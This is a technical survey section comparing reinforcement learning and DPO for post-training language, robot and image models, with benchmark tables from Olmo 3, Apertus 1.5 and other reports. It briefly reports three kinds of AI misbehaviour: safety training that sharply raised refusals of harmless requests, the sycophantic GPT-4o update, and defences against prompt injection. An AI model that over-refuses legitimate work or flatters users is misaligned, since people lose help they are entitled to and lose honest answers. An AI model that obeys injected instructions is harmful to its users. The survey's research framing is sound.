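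The ranking of two models can also depend on the evaluator. On HH-RLHF, the reward model that Xu and colleagues used for evaluation gave iterative DPO a clearly higher score than ordinary DPO, 0.678 against 0.611. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, both models won 55% of the time, and iterative DPO lost slightly more often, at 27% against 24%.

Code tests and maths problems with known answers avoid these biases but have other problems, such as the strict answer formats in Li's experiments. They also measure only part of what training changes. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on chat alone with online DPO, its Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together brought Arena-Hard to 57.1 and Math500 to 57.3.

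## Which tasks suit each method?

Five features of a task matter most for the choice between reward-based and preference-based training:

- whether a program can check success
- how many actions the model takes before anyone can judge the result
- whether the starting model ever succeeds
- whether the model can make new attempts cheaply and safely
- how stable people's preferences are

### Mathematics and code

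Maths problems with known answers and programming problems with tests suit reinforcement learning, because checking an attempt takes little effort and the model can make as many attempts as the budget allows. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 8.2% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning.

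The model has to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can help. If it succeeds 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. That chance falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%, where nearly every group fails completely and gives no signal. Very easy problems also waste compute, because a group in which every attempt succeeds gives no signal either. For the 7B Think model, the Olmo team therefore had the DPO-trained model attempt each problem eight times and dropped the problems it solved more than five times.

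If the model never succeeds at a task, good answers have to come from elsewhere, either as worked solutions to imitate or as the preferred answers in stored pairs. That is why DPO helped much more than GRPO in the experiments on passages that contradict what a model has memorised.

DPO can improve maths performance too. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a family of open models from ETH Zurich and EPFL. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on MATH from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then another 4.9 from online DPO, in which a language model judged only how helpful the answers were. The reinforcement learning run stopped after 480 steps, while scores were still rising, so a longer run might have reduced the gain from DPO.

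### Chat and instruction following

No program can check whether an answer has the right tone, so chat training needs human comparisons, a learned reward or a language model as judge. Programs can check many explicit instructions, such as a word limit, which allows a comparison of the two approaches. Xu, Turki and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned 8B model in several ways:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
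|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, online DPO matched reinforcement learning even though its judge ran no constraint checks. Offline DPO, trained on responses from other models, didn't change the score. Using responses the model generates during training seems to matter more here than using a programmed reward. Online DPO and reinforcement learning didn't get equal effort, though, since less than a quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts were about following instructions.

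Reinforcement learning had shortened the 70B model's average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens, and online DPO alone, which trains on fresh responses, produced short, brittle answers. The team therefore ran offline DPO first, on pairs drawn from 24 other models, and then online DPO. After both stages, responses averaged 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score had risen from 25.9 to 59.4. Judges often favour longer answers, so part of that gain may reflect length.

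Rewarding only what a program can check may make a model worse at conversation. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model on explicit instructions alone, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding maths, code and chat prompts, with a language model scoring the chat responses, kept both scores high.

### Refusals and safety

Safety training has to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. Apertus 1.5 became safer on several benchmarks during its preference and charter training, but Xu, Turki and colleagues found that its refusals of these similar-sounding harmless requests also rose sharply. A developer therefore needs both harmful requests and similar harmless ones in the training data and in the tests.

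A model can learn much of its safety behaviour by imitation. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored highest on safety after supervised fine-tuning (92.1), and slightly lower after DPO (88.9) and reinforcement learning (89.5).

The evidence somewhat favours explicit rewards for limiting harm while keeping a model helpful. Safe RLHF can set a limit on harm with a separate cost model, and on the SafeRLHF dataset PPO produced models that were both safe and more helpful than those trained with DPO. DPO can work for refusals, but the two responses in each pair need to contrast clearly. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar refusals can make refusals less likely.

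DPO is also useful for adding one narrow behaviour. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes models that learned to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is only meant to read. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers ran five stages of GRPO on about 169,000 prompts, then a DPO stage on about 1,000 pairs of the model's own responses. They put DPO last so the general training couldn't undo the resistance to injection.

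### Agents that act over many steps

An agent may search the web, edit files and run programs for dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. If each step goes right 95% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, the agent completes 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. A single reward at the end also gives little information about which step went wrong.

Reinforcement learning still has two advantages here. Software can often check the final result, for example by testing whether a repaired program works. The agent also practises in the situations that its own mistakes create, whereas a fixed set of comparisons includes only situations that earlier agents reached.

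Generating attempts can be the main obstacle. The Apertus team had to leave tool-use prompts out of reinforcement learning because the servers running the tools couldn't keep up. The model also rarely called tools when it reasoned at length first, which left few examples to learn from. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the team used a tool simulator for speed and real sandboxes to verify results.

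Imitation can teach the basics of tool use without live practice. The Olmo team fine-tuned the Instruct models on about 229,000 recorded examples of tool use, 200,000 of them with simulated tools. The 32B model then scored 57.0 on BFCL, which tests how well a model chooses functions and fills in their arguments. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the score only to 58.8.

Direct comparisons on long tasks are rare. DPO slightly outperformed GRPO in the planning experiment. The Apertus 8B model gained 13.1 points on BFCL from DPO and 7.6 from reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning included no tool-use prompts.

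### Robot control

New attempts are even harder to collect with a robot, which moves in real time and can damage itself or its surroundings. Good movement is also hard to describe in a formula. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward instead of writing a formula, but their agents still had to practise in simulation.

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) train the policy from recorded clips without a reward function. They assume that people prefer the clip whose actions are closer to the best ones available, rather than the one with the higher total reward, as is usually assumed. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for reaching a door, and neither of two clips shows it getting there. Both clips have a total reward of zero, but people will probably prefer the one in which the robot moves towards the door.

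The derivation resembles DPO's. If a policy maximises reward while keeping some randomness in its actions, the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$ equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. With $+$ for the preferred clip, $-$ for the other, and $\gamma$ for a discount on later actions, the loss is

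$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

In an example with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, people compare two clips of three actions each. The policy gives the preferred clip's actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.1. It gives the other clip's actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, whose product is 0.01. The policy therefore predicts that people choose the preferred clip $0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) \approx 91\%$ of the time, and training raises that figure further.

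The main experiments used a simulated robot arm and computer-generated labels, so they are only limited evidence about real robots and people. A policy trained on recorded clips can also drift into situations that none of the clips show. Where an accurate simulator and a programmed reward exist, reinforcement learning avoids that problem because the robot can practise safely.

### Image generation

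Judging pictures is often much easier than producing them. Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, where they train a model to write Japanese characters in a given person's style. Choosing the better of two generated characters is much quicker than writing out thousands by hand.

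Their model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. DPO needs the probability of each output, and that is very hard to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of DPO, uses the model's error in predicting noise instead. It adds known noise to both images in a pair and has the policy and the frozen reference model each estimate that noise. With $e$ for the squared error of an estimate, the loss is

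$$-\log \sigma\Big(-k\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose both models start with an error of 0.10 on both images. If training lowers the policy's error to 0.08 on the preferred image and raises it to 0.11 on the other, the bracket equals −0.03. With $k = 100$, the policy then predicts the person's choice with a probability of $\sigma(3)$, or 95%.

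Kuwata and colleagues first trained the model on printed fonts, then on just 30 handwritten characters in the target style. The model generated two versions of 1,333 characters for each of four styles, and the paper's first author chose the better version or discarded the pair as a tie. DPO improved the overall structure of the characters but did not capture the features of brush writing. The labelling rules may have contributed to this failure, since they ranked a clean image and a legible character above fidelity to the style. One person's choices are also weak evidence of what most people would prefer.

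Reinforcement learning can train diffusion models too, by treating each denoising step as an action. This makes most sense when a program or a reward model can already score the images, for instance on how well they match the prompt.

### Small budgets and fixed archives

DPO is usually the practical choice for a team with one or two GPUs because it generates no text during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out. LoRA and similar techniques save memory under either method, so they don't favour one over the other.

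A team with only a fixed archive of comparisons can still use reward-based training if it has enough compute. It can fit a reward model to the archive and use it to score new responses, as Swamy and colleagues did. Both this approach and offline DPO can overoptimise, so the team needs an independent test of quality.

### Preferences that change

An archive of preference data records what people preferred when it was collected. If their preferences change, both a reward model and a DPO policy trained on the archive go out of date. Written criteria, such as rubrics, are easier to revise.

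Apertus 1.5 8B went through a training stage based on written criteria, which is neither reward-based nor preference-based. In this stage, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a judge model reads a response and the published Apertus charter, then writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. Adding this feedback to the prompt changes the probabilities Apertus assigns to the tokens of its original response. Training then moves Apertus towards those probabilities when the prompt doesn't include the feedback.

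The run took about 256 GPU-hours and raised the model's score for following the charter from 56.8 to 66.7. If the charter changed, the developers could repeat the run without collecting new comparisons. The 70B model benefited much less, by 2.4% in a test after its release.

### How Olmo 3 combines the methods

Developers often use both families in sequence. Olmo 3 is the best-documented case, because its developers published scores after each stage. These are the results for the 32B Think model:

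| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (explicit instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| OMEGA (maths) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
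| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples taught the model to write long chains of reasoning. DPO then improved chat and programming most, but slightly weakened instruction following. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss and improved reasoning, but the chat score fell.

Morrison and colleagues put the gains of reinforcement learning over DPO at 8 to 13 points for instruction following and 5 to 6 for complex reasoning. The published scores mostly support this for the two Think models. The main exception is ZebraLogic at 32B, where the gain was only 1.5 points in the first release but 5.6 after the longer run. The Instruct models, by contrast, gained only 1.5 to 3.6 points in instruction following but 4.5 to 10.6 on the two reasoning benchmarks.

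The Olmo team put DPO before reinforcement learning partly because imitation had stopped helping. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team instead used DPO on the same answers paired with much worse ones, the average rose to 72.9. The DPO stage also cost much less than reinforcement learning.

DPO also gave reinforcement learning more to build on. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO-trained model was more likely than the fine-tuned one to solve it at least once, and reinforcement learning can make such occasional successes more reliable.

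Ettinger and colleagues tested the value of the DPO stage on the 7B Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Including DPO raised the final average by 2.2 points, but each score comes from one evaluation run. A third of the difference comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions with the noisiest scores in the team's suite. On OMEGA, which resembles the training problems, reinforcement learning reached about the same level with or without DPO, but on chat the DPO-trained model kept its lead throughout.

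This test shows that DPO is useful before reinforcement learning, but not that it has to come first, because the team didn't try DPO afterwards. Apertus 1.5 runs DPO after reinforcement learning, and its average score also rose at each stage. The choice of order may depend on which behaviour the developer most wants to protect. Chat scores fell during the final reinforcement learning stage for three of the four Olmo 3 models, whereas the final DPO stages of Apertus 1.5 70B greatly improved chat and lowered IFEval by only one point.

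### What other developers do

Recent reports on open models describe many combinations:

| Model | Training stages, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, online DPO, SDPO |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then both again |
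| Qwen3 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a "fusion" stage, more reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO for separate expert models, then distillation into one model |

The entries for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are based on *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning isn't always necessary. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after these stages, includes a version of Olmo 3 that was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

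*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as maths, coding, agents and instruction following. A single model then generates fresh responses and learns to match the experts' probabilities for them, so this stage doesn't need a reward. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), another set of technical notes, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text, for tasks that are hard to verify.

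Moonshot AI also relies on reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and joint reinforcement learning on text and images. The earlier *Kimi K2* combined verifiable rewards with a reward based on the model's own judgements. For tasks such as creative writing, the model used a rubric to compare pairs of its outputs, and the results became rewards. Reward-based training can therefore use pairwise preferences without DPO.

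Closed laboratories disclose little about their current methods. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it combines several reward signals but did not describe the full method. Open weights don't guarantee open training data either. NVIDIA's model page *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* lists the data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed.

A developer's choice of method is weak evidence that the method is better, because the choice also depends on the team's existing hardware, software and data, and developers rarely publish the alternatives they rejected. Many leading developers use reinforcement learning, which shows that it can produce strong models at large scale, but not that DPO would have done worse with the same data and effort.

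### Matching the method to the task

| Feature of the task | Method it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check success, and the model sometimes succeeds | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Strong that it helps; weak that it beats online DPO |
| The model almost never succeeds | Imitation or DPO on stored answers, then reinforcement learning | Moderate |
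| Quality depends on taste, and new responses are cheap | Online DPO, or reinforcement learning with a learned reward | Moderate; neither is clearly better |
| The model must follow explicit instructions | Reinforcement learning and online DPO together | Moderate; the combination did best in one team's tests |
| The model must limit harm and stay helpful | Reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the two goals | Moderate to weak; few direct comparisons |
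| The agent takes many steps and can practise in a sandbox | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Weak; mostly developers' choices |
| New attempts are dangerous or expensive, as with robots | Preference-based training on recorded behaviour | Weak; mostly simulations |
| People can compare outputs more easily than make them, as with images | Diffusion-DPO for image models | Weak to moderate; the handwriting study had one annotator |
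| The team has little compute and a fixed set of comparisons | Offline DPO | Strong on cost; moderate on quality |
| Preferences change often | Rubrics or written rules that developers can edit | Weak; little direct testing |
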